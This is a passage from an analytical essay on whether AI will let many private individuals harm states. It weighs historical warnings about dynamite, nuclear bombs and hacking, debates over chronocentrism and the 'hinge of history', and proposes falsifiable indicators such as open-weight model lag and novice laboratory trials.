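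### Four ways for a warning to turn out

People outside governments learned how to design a nuclear bomb, but they couldn't get the material, so the number who could build one stayed close to zero. Dynamite and hacking tools did spread, and people used both to do real harm, but states survived it.

Small drones are closer to a case in which the ability spread but few people used it. Hobbyists own millions of them, and armies and armed groups use them as weapons on a huge scale, yet attacks by individuals are still rare. Biology may be another such case. Thousands of people can probably assemble a virus, and Transformer describes successful attacks with pathogens as exceedingly rare. But if no suitable virus is publicly known, the ability to start a pandemic hasn't really spread, and we can infer little about motives from the rarity of attacks.

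The remaining possibility is that the danger was real and prevention worked. Aircraft hijacking is a fairly clear example. Hijackers took over more than 130 American planes between 1968 and 1972, when almost anyone could carry a gun on board. In January 1973 the government made airlines screen every passenger, and the number of hijackings fell from about 30 in 1972 to one or two in 1973. Screening doesn't explain the whole drop, because Cuba, the hijackers' favourite destination, agreed in February to punish them or send them back.

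### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

We can see that prevention worked against hijacking because there were hijackings before it began. When a government acts before any attack and none follows, we can't tell whether prevention worked or the warning was a false alarm.

Suppose a real danger has a 50% chance of causing an attack within a decade, and precautions cut this to 5%. Suppose also that the chance of an attack after a false alarm is 1%. With precautions, the chance of a decade without an attack is 95% if the danger was real and 99% if it wasn't, so a quiet decade is very weak evidence that the warning was a false alarm. Without precautions, the chances would be 50% and 99%, and a quiet decade would be much stronger evidence.

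Lists of failed predictions often ignore the possibility that people prevented the predicted disaster. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* counts pollution among the technological disasters that never came. Yet it also describes how wealthy countries made factories filter their waste and replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those who predicted a poisoned world may have exaggerated, but they were describing what would happen if nobody did these things.

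The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim to have prevented the disaster. We can check such a claim in a few ways.

One way to test an earlier warning is to look at places that took fewer precautions. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the year 2000 as 1900. Pinker lists the "Y2K bug" among false prophecies, but many programmers think their work prevented a disaster. Countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and had few serious problems, which suggests the danger was smaller than people feared. The comparison isn't perfect, since those countries also used software that American companies had already fixed.

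An earlier warning is also easier to check if the person who gave it said in advance what prevention would require, as Allison did. He wanted governments to lock up all existing bomb material, stop new production, and allow no new nuclear states. Security did improve at many sites, but North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and Iran greatly expanded its enrichment of uranium. Much of what Allison asked for didn't happen, and neither did the attack, so he probably overestimated the danger. Likewise, in January 2010 the members of the 2008 commission gave the US government an F for its preparations to respond to a biological attack, so they can't easily credit those preparations for the absence of such an attack in the years that followed.

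By these tests, prevention deserves some credit for the absence of homemade nuclear bombs, but we can't tell how much. Thieves stole bomb material and police recovered some of it, but we don't know whether any buyer could have turned it into a weapon.

### Two reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases we compare a new case with to estimate its odds. If most warnings in the set did not come true, the new one probably will not either, but someone has to decide which warnings belong in the set.

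The table covers the warnings above. It leaves out the ricin letters, and it counts Rees's prediction as a failure because he lost the bet under the agreed rule.

| Warning | Did the predicted harm happen? | Did many more people become able to attack this way? | Did people do real harm this way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsons, dynamite (1886) | no | yes | yes |
| Taylor, homemade nuclear bombs (1974) | no | no | no |
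| "Digital Pearl Harbor" (from 1991) | no | yes | yes |
| Rees, a million biological casualties (2002) | no (disputed) | unclear | no (disputed) |
| Allison, nuclear attack on America (2004) | no | no | no |
| Lugar's survey, nuclear attack anywhere (2005) | no | no | no |
| US commission, weapons of mass destruction (2008) | no | no | no |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) | partly | yes | yes |

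Of the eight warnings, seven failed (88%), or six (75%) if Covid-19 came from a laboratory. Of the three warnings where the head count clearly rose, two failed (67%).

The difference is larger if we count a warning as failed when nobody went on to do real harm in the new way. By that measure, five of the eight warnings failed (63%), but none of the three did. A sceptic can therefore cite a failure rate of 88%, and a believer zero, from the same eight cases.

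Including more kinds of warning strengthens the sceptic's case further. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, by the security analyst James Lewis, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of famine and overpopulation. Palladium also discusses fears of air war, radioactive "cobalt bombs", nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. If we add those six to the eight above and count all six as failures, 13 of the 14 warnings (93%) failed.

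But these additions are poor comparisons. None was about individuals gaining the power to harm states. Two of the predictions were never fully tested, because nobody built a cobalt bomb or fought the large nuclear war that was supposed to cause a nuclear winter. Lewis also lists a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, and counts it as wrong because Covid-19 killed seven million. But the World Health Organization estimates about 15 million deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, including those not recorded as Covid-19, so the warning was much closer to the truth than most forecasts.

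The narrower class has problems too. It has only three cases, and even if they were a random sample, no failures in three would be compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 70%. We also judge that an ability has spread partly by seeing people use it, which almost guarantees a failure rate of zero. Rees's warning shows how much this judgment matters. If we decide that the head count for biology did rise, because more people can now assemble viruses, the narrower class has four cases. The predicted harm did not occur in three of them (75%), and one led to no known harm at all (25%).

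Which class AI belongs in depends on whether it increases the number of people who can do a given level of harm, which is premise 3 of the original argument. AI probably does increase the number who can stop a government service. The best precedents for that are dynamite and hacking, which suggest frequent harm that states survive. Whether AI increases the number who can kill tens of thousands of people depends on whether a suitable virus is publicly known and whether AI can make up for missing laboratory skill. If either condition fails, the best precedent is the homemade nuclear bomb, where people had the instructions but lacked something else they needed. If both hold, none of the eight cases is a close match, because thousands of people did not gain the power to kill on that scale in any of them.

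## Judge the argument that every generation thinks its time is special

Anyone who argues that no past case closely matches AI can expect the common reply that people have always found a reason why their own time was different. The historical evidence for this reply is weaker than most people who use it suppose, and even strong evidence would support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw.

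### Whether every generation has thought so

In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the term chronocentrism for the belief that one's own times matter more than any others. Bellemare's *Chronocentrism* quotes a sharper definition from the journalist Tom Standage: "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of history". But we can't tell how common the belief is from the fact that it has a name.

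Harper (2024), in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, writes that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last. He studies the history of Western fears about extinction, so people who make this argument could reasonably cite him. But he also says in the essay that these fears flare up when science, technology or world politics changes quickly, then die down as people get used to the change.

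His main example is the 1920s. In 1924 Winston Churchill argued in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity had, for the first time, the tools to exterminate itself. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had similar fears. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, worried one Japanese biology professor so much that he set out to build kinder robots. If fears like these come and go, some generations must have been fairly calm, so the line about nearly every generation is an exaggeration.

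Palladium dates the first popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation to just after the First World War. During the Industrial Revolution, Benjamin Franklin watched an early hot-air balloon and hoped that air power would convince kings that war was foolish. From the 1860s, trains and factories were changing ordinary people's lives, and some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Earlier Christian movements had expected Christ to transform the world into a paradise. After 1918, nearly every commentator in the West seemed to fear that ever more powerful weapons would end civilisation.

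These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer counts more broadly than either. His examples of people who expected a total transformation include the Jacobins of the French Revolution and a Xhosa girl in southern Africa who promised that killing her people's cattle would drive out the British. Somebody has held a belief of this broad kind in most periods, while the record of fears about technology covers about a century.

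The claim about AI is narrower still, because it concerns private people gaining the power to harm states. Albert Parsons made that claim about dynamite in 1886, before the date Palladium gives for fears about civilisation as a whole. But the record is too short and patchy to support "every generation", because 140 years is only five or six generations and the best-known warnings of this kind come from the 1880s and the years since 1970.

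We also know more about what famous writers thought than about what everyone else thought. Harper describes extinction panics as "elite panics", which politicians, executives and intellectuals start and spread. Pollsters began asking the public only recently. In 2012 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 21 countries whether the world would end in their lifetime, and 14% said it would. In 2022, 39% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that humanity was living in the end times, many of them presumably for religious reasons. These are large minorities rather than whole generations, and neither poll asked about individuals harming states.

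The people who raised the alarm were also partly right. Churchill wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day have the force of a thousand tons of explosive, and Haldane wrote about the destruction that energy from inside the atom could cause. Twenty-one years after Churchill's essay, a much larger bomb exploded over Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. Churchill was wrong that humanity could already exterminate itself, but right that weapons were about to change enormously. Harper himself calls today's problems "fundamentally new", so it is awkward to cite him as evidence that the history of such fears discredits the latest one.

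### What a constant alarm can show

Suppose, though, that the history is right and that people raise the alarm in almost every period. To see what follows, we need two terms from probability. A prior is the probability we give to a claim before we consider the evidence at hand. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. We update the prior by turning it into odds and multiplying:

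new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that many more people really do gain the power to harm states in 5% of periods, and that people raise the alarm in all of those periods and in 95% of the others. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so hearing one raises the probability that ours is such a period from 5% to 5.2%.

The reply is therefore right that an alarm is almost no evidence that the present is special, but it is almost no evidence against that either. The fact that people always say this is a reason to keep the estimate at 5%, not to lower it. The 5% itself has to come from other evidence, such as how often periods have really changed.

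Now suppose we make a measurement whose result is 20 times as likely in a changed period as in an ordinary one. The prior odds are 1 to 19, so the new odds are 20 to 19, and the probability rises from 5% to 51%. Someone in 1886 or 1924 could feel just as alarmed as we do, but nobody then could have watched a computer program take over a simulated company network without help. The fact that earlier generations were alarmed is no reason to ignore that result. (It doesn't follow that the result has a ratio of 20. A model could do well in a test and still enable few people to harm a state.)

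Measurements can also make the claim less likely. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found no significant effect. A trial of this kind would get that result about 95% of the time if AI made no difference, and 27% of the time if AI tripled the odds of success. The likelihood ratio for a tripling compared with no effect is therefore 0.27/0.95, or about 0.28. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely, and ignored all others, should now put the chance of a tripling at about 22%.

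However, chronocentrism can affect measurements too, because people who are already alarmed choose many of the tests and decide which results to publicise. Suppose a test would always give an alarming result in a changed period, and would give one by chance 5% of the time in an ordinary period. An alarming result is then 20 times as likely in a changed period. But if researchers run ten such independent tests and announce only the most alarming result, they will have an alarming result to announce in about 40% of ordinary periods. The announcement is then only 2.5 times as likely in a changed period, and it raises a 5% prior probability that the period has changed to only 12%. So the sceptic has good reason to ask how many tests there were and who chose them, but has to ask this about particular evidence.

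deBoer has an answer for people who say that earlier prophets were wrong but they are right. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he points out that the earlier prophets also thought they were cleverer than everyone before them. This is a good reply to confidence, which is about as common among people who are wrong as among people who are right. It is a poor reply to a test result. He also says that the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. That bet does win on almost every day, but people could have made it just as confidently on the day before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its good record doesn't help us to identify the exceptions.

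### Alexander's objections to the temporal Copernican principle

deBoer also gives a reason to start with a very low prior. Copernicus showed that the Earth has no special place in the heavens. deBoer's temporal Copernican principle is that, without extraordinary evidence, we should assume that we have no special place in human history either. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years in total, of which about 250,000 have passed. A person who lives to 100 will be alive for only ".33%" of that time, so deBoer thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if it included the most important period.

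The essayist Scott Alexander, whom deBoer lists among those who break the rule, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He first notes a probable slip in deBoer's arithmetic, since a hundred years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, not 0.33%. The correction makes the coincidence ten times less likely, so the slip doesn't damage deBoer's argument.

Alexander then tests the principle against two dangers. He thinks humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He also thinks the biggest climate shock in human history is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, which would be a very unlikely coincidence if such events were equally likely in every century. The nuclear example is convincing, since nobody could have come close to nuclear war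 before nuclear weapons existed. The climate example is weaker because, as Alexander concedes, a larger change took place about 130,000 years ago, though over thousands of years.

Alexander's main objection is that deBoer treats all events as equally likely in any year. That is true of some events, such as asteroid strikes, but the likelihood of others depends on how many people are alive or how fast technology is advancing. The table gives Alexander's estimates of how likely each kind of event is to happen within a present-day lifetime.

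| What the event depends on | Example | Chance that it falls in a present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years passing | the biggest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People living | the greatest playwright | 7% |
| Technology advancing | the most important invention so far | about 15% |

deBoer mentions the 7% himself, as the share of all humans ever born who are alive today, but he uses it to show how small the present is. Alexander's 15% comes partly from economic growth. World output has roughly tripled in deBoer's lifetime, which Alexander reckons is about 20% of all growth in history if we count each doubling equally. That figure depends on where we start. A tripling is 20% of the total only if output has grown about 240-fold altogether. If it is 40,000 times what it was ten thousand years ago, a tripling is only about 10%. Even so, 10% is hundreds of times larger than 0.033%.

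Alexander uses the 15% to get a prior of about 30% for a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution in a person's lifetime. There have been two such changes, so a lifetime with 15% of all technological progress should contain 0.3 of them on average. The reasoning is sensible, but two events are very few to estimate a rate from. If they happen at random as technology advances, the 95% confidence interval for the rate puts the chance of at least one in such a lifetime between about 4% and 66%. Alexander suggests perhaps 7% for the end of the world, but admits that he doesn't know how to do the calculation, because the end could be millions of years away.

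Alexander also thinks the choice of prior matters less than deBoer supposes. The chance that a random person was born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should stop relying on that number. deBoer could accept this, since he allows that a time can be special if there is extraordinary evidence for it. He and Alexander disagree mostly about how much evidence is enough.

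For harm to states, technological change is clearly a better measure of history than years. Nobody could have bought dynamite in the Stone Age or attacked a computer network in 1900. We should therefore not use 0.033% as the prior for the claim about AI.

### deBoer's rejoinder

deBoer, in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, answers that we are more likely to live in ordinary times than extraordinary ones by definition. He adds that, on Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s had as much cause as we do to think their times extraordinary.

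Alexander could agree with the second point. Someone who lived through the 1910s saw a world war, a terrible influenza pandemic and the spread of cars and electricity, and would not obviously have been wrong to think the times extraordinary.

Most of deBoer's reply is about growth. Drawing on the economist Robert Gordon, he argues that daily life changed far more between 1870 and 1970 than it has since. In the 1910s, about 15% of American babies died in their first year. The figure was 2.6% by 1960 and 0.6% by 2010. An American who travelled in time from 1910 to 1960 would be astonished by the plumbing, refrigerators and motorways, while one who went from 1960 to 2010 would find most of the house familiar. If progress has already slowed, deBoer argues, we shouldn't expect endless exponential growth.

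This is a fair objection to some forecasts about AI, but it also undermines his principle. If he is right, 1870 to 1970 was an extraordinary century, and anyone who lived through it would have been wrong to think it was ordinary. The slowdown is also only loosely related to attacks on states, because attack software could get cheaper while a country's plumbing and life expectancy stayed the same.

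For the same reason, the bet that deBoer later offered Alexander would not settle this question. According to Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer proposed to bet that the economy would stay basically normal until February 2029, judged by measures such as unemployment and wages. DeBoer could easily win that bet even if thousands more people became able to shut down a tax office.

### MacAskill's arguments about the hinge of history

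In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) makes a more careful argument that the present is probably not the most influential time there will ever be. The claim that it is is called the hinge of history hypothesis. MacAskill wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should spend their money now or save it, so he calls one time more influential than another if such a person would rather give extra resources, for immediate use, to someone with the same aims living at the first time than at the second.

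His first argument starts from a very low prior that this century is the most influential. Stars may keep forming for another trillion years. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting that long, the expected number of centuries is at least a million, so the prior is about one in a million. If the most influential century has to come in the first tenth of history, the prior rises to one in 100,000.

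MacAskill doubts that our evidence could overcome such odds. Raising the probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten would take a likelihood ratio of more than 10,000, and he estimates that a medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance has a ratio of about 3. He assumes that we would certainly see signs of a hinge if we lived at one, and people would see equally persuasive signs in one ordinary century out of a hundred. That gives a ratio of 100, which raises the probability only to one in 1,000.

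He thinks one in a hundred is generous to the hypothesis, since people might have seen such signs at the birth of Christianity, during the Reformation and in both world wars. If they saw them in 95 centuries out of a hundred, the ratio would be 1.05 and the prior would hardly move. (After weighing other considerations, such as today's unusually fast growth, he puts his own estimate at 0.1% to 1%, but says that it feels made up.)

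He also explains why the belief is suspicious as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but a perfect order, unlike a jumbled one, should make us suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. Similarly, poor reasoning could easily lead people to conclude that they live in the most influential century, but it would rarely lead them to conclude that they live in the 1,047th most influential.

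MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence has been growing, so later people will probably have more than we do. Someone in 1600 couldn't have known about AI, or how long humanity might last, so they had little idea how to improve the distant future. Even in 1990, he says, people didn't know about the risks from AI. Our successors will probably find us just as ignorant, which is a reason to save resources for them.

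### Mogensen's criticisms

MacAskill developed both arguments in a 2022 book chapter, and Mogensen (2022) replied in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* that neither should convince us.

He argues against the low prior by showing that, if N is the number of centuries left, the prior should be the average of 1/N, not one divided by the average of N. Suppose civilisation has an even chance of ending after this century and an even chance of lasting a million centuries. The average is about 500,000 centuries, and dividing one by it gives a prior of one in 500,000. But in half the cases this is the only century left, so it must be the most influential of those that remain, and the correct prior is just over 50%.

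Mogensen applies this to people. MacAskill's chapter supposes that there could be a trillion trillion people to come, which would make the chance that we are among the million most influential people one in a million trillion. But if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, Mogensen's method gives at least one in 77,000. That is more than ten trillion times higher but still low, so his correction removes the absurdly small prior without making the hypothesis likely.

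MacAskill had already amended his 2019 essay in March 2020 to say that the prior should be one in n if civilisation lasts n centuries, and that he wanted to discuss the claim that we are at the hinge and also have an enormous future ahead. Mogensen objects to building the enormous future into the hypothesis. People such as Derek Parfit, from whom MacAskill takes the phrase, call the present a hinge because humanity might not survive it. If we define the hinge so that humanity is certain to survive for a very long time, preventing extinction is no longer urgent, and that urgency was the point of the idea.

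Mogensen objects to the argument from growing influence because MacAskill mostly compares earlier people with us, which doesn't establish a steady trend. MacAskill would also need to show that people in 1600, say, had more influence than people in 1200. Mogensen also finds it odd to call earlier people less influential, since what they did affected everyone who came later, including us.

MacAskill can avoid this oddity because he counts only direct spending, not investment, but Mogensen can't find a clear line between the two. For example, using one's time to recruit more altruists counts as investment, while changing a society's values in a lasting way seems to count as spending. Finally, investment may also have been getting more effective. If it has improved at the same rate as spending, the trend gives us no reason to prefer saving.

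These criticisms weaken MacAskill's case, but they don't show that we live at the hinge of history, and Mogensen doesn't claim they do. More importantly, the claim about AI can be true even if MacAskill is right.

### Different without being the most important

The claim about AI compares the present with the past by one measure, the number of people able to harm states. Any number of periods can differ from all earlier ones, although only one can be the most important ever. For example, people in almost every generation since the Black Death could have said that more people were alive than ever before, and nearly all of them would have been right. A sceptic who dismissed the latest population figure because every generation says the same thing would have been wrong.

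MacAskill also considers the weaker claim that the present is merely one of the most influential times. He answers that being in the top ten is only ten times as likely as being first, and so still very unlikely. This works against anyone who ranks the present against the whole of the future. But even if far more people could harm states in 2100 than now, the present would still be different from 1950. Even Palladium's sceptical essay accepts that technology's power to destroy grows over time, and that we are surely closer to being able to destroy civilisation than people were in 1918.

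This weaker claim should have a higher prior. In the 140 years since Parsons praised dynamite, at least two technologies, dynamite and hacking, have given many more people the means to do limited harm to a state. If such changes happen at random about once every 70 years, the chance of at least one in any 30 years is about 35%. It is therefore fairly ordinary to predict that AI is bringing another change of that size.

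No technology has yet given thousands of private people the power to kill tens of thousands, so we have no past cases to count. One way to get a prior is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has never happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Nearly five 30-year periods have passed since 1886, which gives a chance of about 14%. If we count from the first written records, about 5,000 years ago, there are about 167 periods and the chance is 0.6%.

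Neither starting date is obviously right. The longer count includes thousands of years in which nobody could have invented a weapon of this kind, so it probably makes the prior too low. The shorter count starts from a famous warning and assumes that every rate is equally likely before we look at the record, so it may make the prior too high. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would raise a prior of 0.6% to about 11%, but a prior of 14% to about 77%. Two people who agree about every test of AI could therefore still disagree about whether the claim is probably true.

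deBoer could accept the weaker claim without giving up his principle, because he directs it mainly at predictions that AI will overhaul civilisation. He even expects gene editing to transform many parts of human life within a hundred years. But a weaker claim also justifies less. Someone who shows that AI lets more people interrupt government services has not shown that the world is in an emergency unlike any before it.

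### Whether survival has biased the record

Harper draws some comfort from the fact that humanity has survived every generation that expected to be the last. But if one of those generations had been right, nobody would be left to record it. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow, and argued that it makes us underestimate the risk of the worst disasters.

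Suppose a certain catastrophe had a chance P of happening during some past period, and that if it happened, there was a chance Q that people would still exist today. Among all the possible histories that contain people today, the share that include the catastrophe is:

PQ / (PQ + 1 − P)

Suppose a catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening. If people were 90% likely to survive it, it would appear in 9.1% of the histories that have survivors, which is close to the true 10%. If they had only a 1% chance of surviving, it would appear in about 0.1% of those histories. Survivors who relied on their own records would then tend to underestimate the danger by a factor of about 90.

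Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in the 2024 paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, deny that this is a bias. A common objection uses Russian roulette. Suppose you have a six-chamber revolver and don't know whether it holds one bullet or five. You pull the trigger three times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and you survive. You couldn't have observed your own death, but you should still be confident that there was one bullet, because your chance of surviving was about 58% with one bullet and only 0.5% with five. By the same reasoning, a long history of survival is evidence that the danger was low.

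Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the player existed before the game and might not have survived it, whereas we exist only because humanity had already lasted long enough to produce us. Whether this difference matters depends on how we should reason about our own existence, and philosophers don't agree on that. Historians can partly avoid the problem by studying smaller disasters and narrow escapes, such as the false alarm of 1983, because these leave witnesses.

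We don't have to settle this dispute to judge whether individuals can harm states. An attack that killed 10,000 people, or even one that brought down a government, would leave billions of people alive to record it, so Q would be almost exactly one. If no individual has yet carried out such an attack, the anthropic shadow gives us no reason to discount that evidence. The effect could hide only a disaster that left almost nobody alive, such as an extremely deadly engineered pandemic. But people have had the necessary biotechnology for only a few decades, so even without the anthropic shadow, a record with no such disaster would be too short to reassure us much.

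## Choose observations that could settle the dispute

Nearly every attack on a state would leave survivors to record it, so believers and sceptics could agree now on which future events would count against their views, but few have. In his CSIS essay on AI and earlier panics, the security analyst James Lewis writes that the question isn't whether people who call AI an existential threat are right, "since they are not", and he describes no event that would change his mind. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says of a major AI-assisted attack that "something's eventually going to happen". His prediction has no deadline, so it can't be proved wrong.

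### What a good test needs

A good test has a harm threshold, a deadline, a measure that neither side controls, and, for each side, a possible result that it would count against its own view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly advises planners to choose concrete triggers for revising a forecast, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. That trigger would show what AI can do, but not who could use it to harm a state.

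A result can help settle the dispute only if one side thinks it much less likely than the other does, and people often forget to check this. The prediction that some terrorist will use AI to plan an attack before 2030 has a deadline, but it doesn't help, because it has already come true and sceptics never denied that it would.

Sceptical forecasts should be testable too. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect of AI on extremists will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That phrase could describe a 10% increase in deaths or a tenfold one. The forecast would be testable if it meant, for example, that no attack by three or fewer people will kill 1,000 people before 2030.

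### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich. In a pre-mortem, people imagine a future failure and work out its likely causes. Casper and his colleagues study how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur.

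Casper told the Harvard Gazette that an attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some frontier AI laws use the same thresholds. He expects the attacker to have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

Casper has done better than most people in this dispute by publishing predictions that could turn out false. But his predictions about how the first attack will happen can't be checked until there is one, so they don't test whether one will happen. His expectation about which kind of model will be used also rules out very little, since only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would count against it. After such an attack, people would be tempted to call the safeguards poor. He could prevent this by listing in advance the models whose safeguards he considers good.

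These expectations also don't distinguish individuals from groups, so an attack by an insurgent army could confirm them as easily as an attack by one person acting alone. Juelich's evidence is about organisations. She interviewed the former Boko Haram members, and she adds in Homeland Security Newswire that the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, used Claude Code instead of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. This is a striking example of AI replacing a specialist, but it involved a group that already had the rocket.

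The threshold is also low for a claim about states. The lorry driver in Nice killed 86 people without help from AI. A loss of $1 billion is more than 1% of Costa Rica's yearly income, but the United States would have to lose about $300 billion to pass the income threshold.

Casper does make one near-term prediction. Because open-weight models have stayed about six months behind closed ones, he thinks one might match the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas" 2026. AISI could check this by testing open models with its existing exercises. If no open model has caught up by the middle of 2027, the lag will have roughly doubled, and the earlier estimate of how many people can use a strong model without safeguards was probably too high.

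### Forecasts that already have dates

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June. Respondents estimated the probability that, before the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 35% among the public.

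The experts also thought that, if such an event happened, it had a one in four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though medians don't combine exactly.

A "yes" to this question wouldn't show that individuals can harm states, because the event could happen without an attacker, for example if a faulty program crashed two trains. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and they thought deliberate use of AI as a weapon was less likely.

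Sentinel, a team of forecasters, put the chance of a cyberattack or campaign causing more than $15 billion in damage by 20 April 2027 at 14%, with a range of 5% to 25%. The threshold and deadline are clear, but a government could carry out such an attack, as Russia did with NotPetya. To test the claim about AI, we also need to know who attacked and whether they could have done it before.

### Six indicators

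The table lists six things to watch until the end of 2029. The author chose the cut-offs, and other people could reasonably choose different ones now, but not after seeing the results. A result between the two cut-offs supports neither side.

| Indicator | Favours "different" | Favours "much as before" | Who publishes it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill of people caught in AI-assisted attacks | over half had no relevant training or experience | under 10% had none | courts, AI developers and security companies, case by case |
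| Share of those attacks by three people or fewer | over half | under 10% | nobody regularly |
| Losses to states from private attackers | one attack costs a large state 1% of a year's income, or 20 national governments lose a service for three days in one year | no attack costs a large state 0.1%, and no more than five governments a year lose a service | nobody for states; the FBI for American victims of cybercrime |
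| Laboratory success of novices with current models | at least 25% complete the core tasks, three times the rate without AI | under 10% complete them | Hong and colleagues, for mid-2025 models only (5.2%) |
| Time until open-weight models match restricted ones | under 6 months | over 18 months | AISI, for cyber (four to seven months) |
| Time from the private report of a serious flaw to a fix on working systems | longer than the open-weight lag | less than half the lag | Tuskira, as an estimate (three to five months) |

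On current figures, the laboratory trial supports "much as before", though it used old models. The open-weight lag is close to the cut-off for "different", and the repair time is too uncertain to support either side. Nobody publishes enough data to fill in the other rows.

The rows about attackers need at least 20 cases each. If half of all attackers acted alone, a sample of three would include no lone attacker one time in eight, and the result would wrongly favour "much as before". With 20 cases, that mistake would almost never happen.

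People who get caught are also probably less careful than those who don't, so the row on skill will make attackers look less skilled than they are. We can partly correct for this by asking the same question about computer criminals caught before 2023, when AI could help them much less.

Deciding what "AI-assisted" means is harder. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* reports that he had talked to a chatbot he treated as his girlfriend about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. A court convicted him of treason, not terrorism. The chatbot may have encouraged him, but using a crossbow takes no special knowledge, so the case is no evidence that AI made him more skilled.

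Similar doubts apply to a count by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, the group has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI gave practical help with an attack or plot, with over 70 associated deaths. That is about two deaths per case, and we don't know how many of those people would have died anyway. The count would also rise if terrorists adopted chatbots only as fast as everyone else. If AI-assisted attacks increase but the total number of successful attacks doesn't, AI has probably replaced search engines more than it has created new attackers.

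For that reason the row on losses counts all attacks by private people, whether or not they used AI. The cut-off of five governments a year is close to recent experience. In 2022, for instance, cyberattacks disrupted government services in Costa Rica, Montenegro and Vanuatu.

The FBI's figures are a poor substitute for a count of this kind because they cover money that victims reported losing, not harm to the state. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the total at nearly $21 billion in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The median expert expected it to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. $70 billion is less than a quarter of 1% of American income, and the losses would be spread over a huge number of crimes.

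Losses could also rise without any increase in the number of people able to attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that if AI runs whole attacks at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on the AI's ability rather than the number of attackers. One criminal could then do the work of a hundred. That would be bad for states, but it wouldn't show that AI had given many thousands of people the power to harm them.

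### What a quiet few years would prove

The more attacks we would expect if the sceptics were wrong, the more the absence of attacks counts in their favour.

If 30,000 people were able to start a deadly epidemic, and each had a one in a million chance per year of succeeding, the attack formula gives an 8.6% chance of at least one such epidemic in three years. The chance of no such epidemic in that time would therefore be about 91% if the claim were true and close to 100% if it were false. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.91, so three years without such an epidemic, up to the end of 2029, would be only weak evidence against the claim.

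Counting attacks on government services, by contrast, could test the earlier illustration, in which 80,000 newly capable people made 40 successful attacks a year on small states. If only three small states lose a service in each of the next three years, the illustration must be badly wrong. We still wouldn't know whether it overestimated the number of capable people or the share of them who would try.

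We should assess the threat of mass deaths mainly by testing what people can do in laboratory trials and tracking whether anyone has published a suitable virus, but we can count the attacks that interrupt services.

### The same questions in 1886, 1975, 2000 and 2026

We can try a test on the past before we rely on it. The table applies four questions to the present and to the years when people feared dynamite, homemade nuclear bombs and attack programs anyone could run. The last question has two rows because people at the time couldn't know how things would turn out. The answers are the author's judgements.

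| Question | 1886 | 1975 | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone measure the head count? | no | partly | no | partly |
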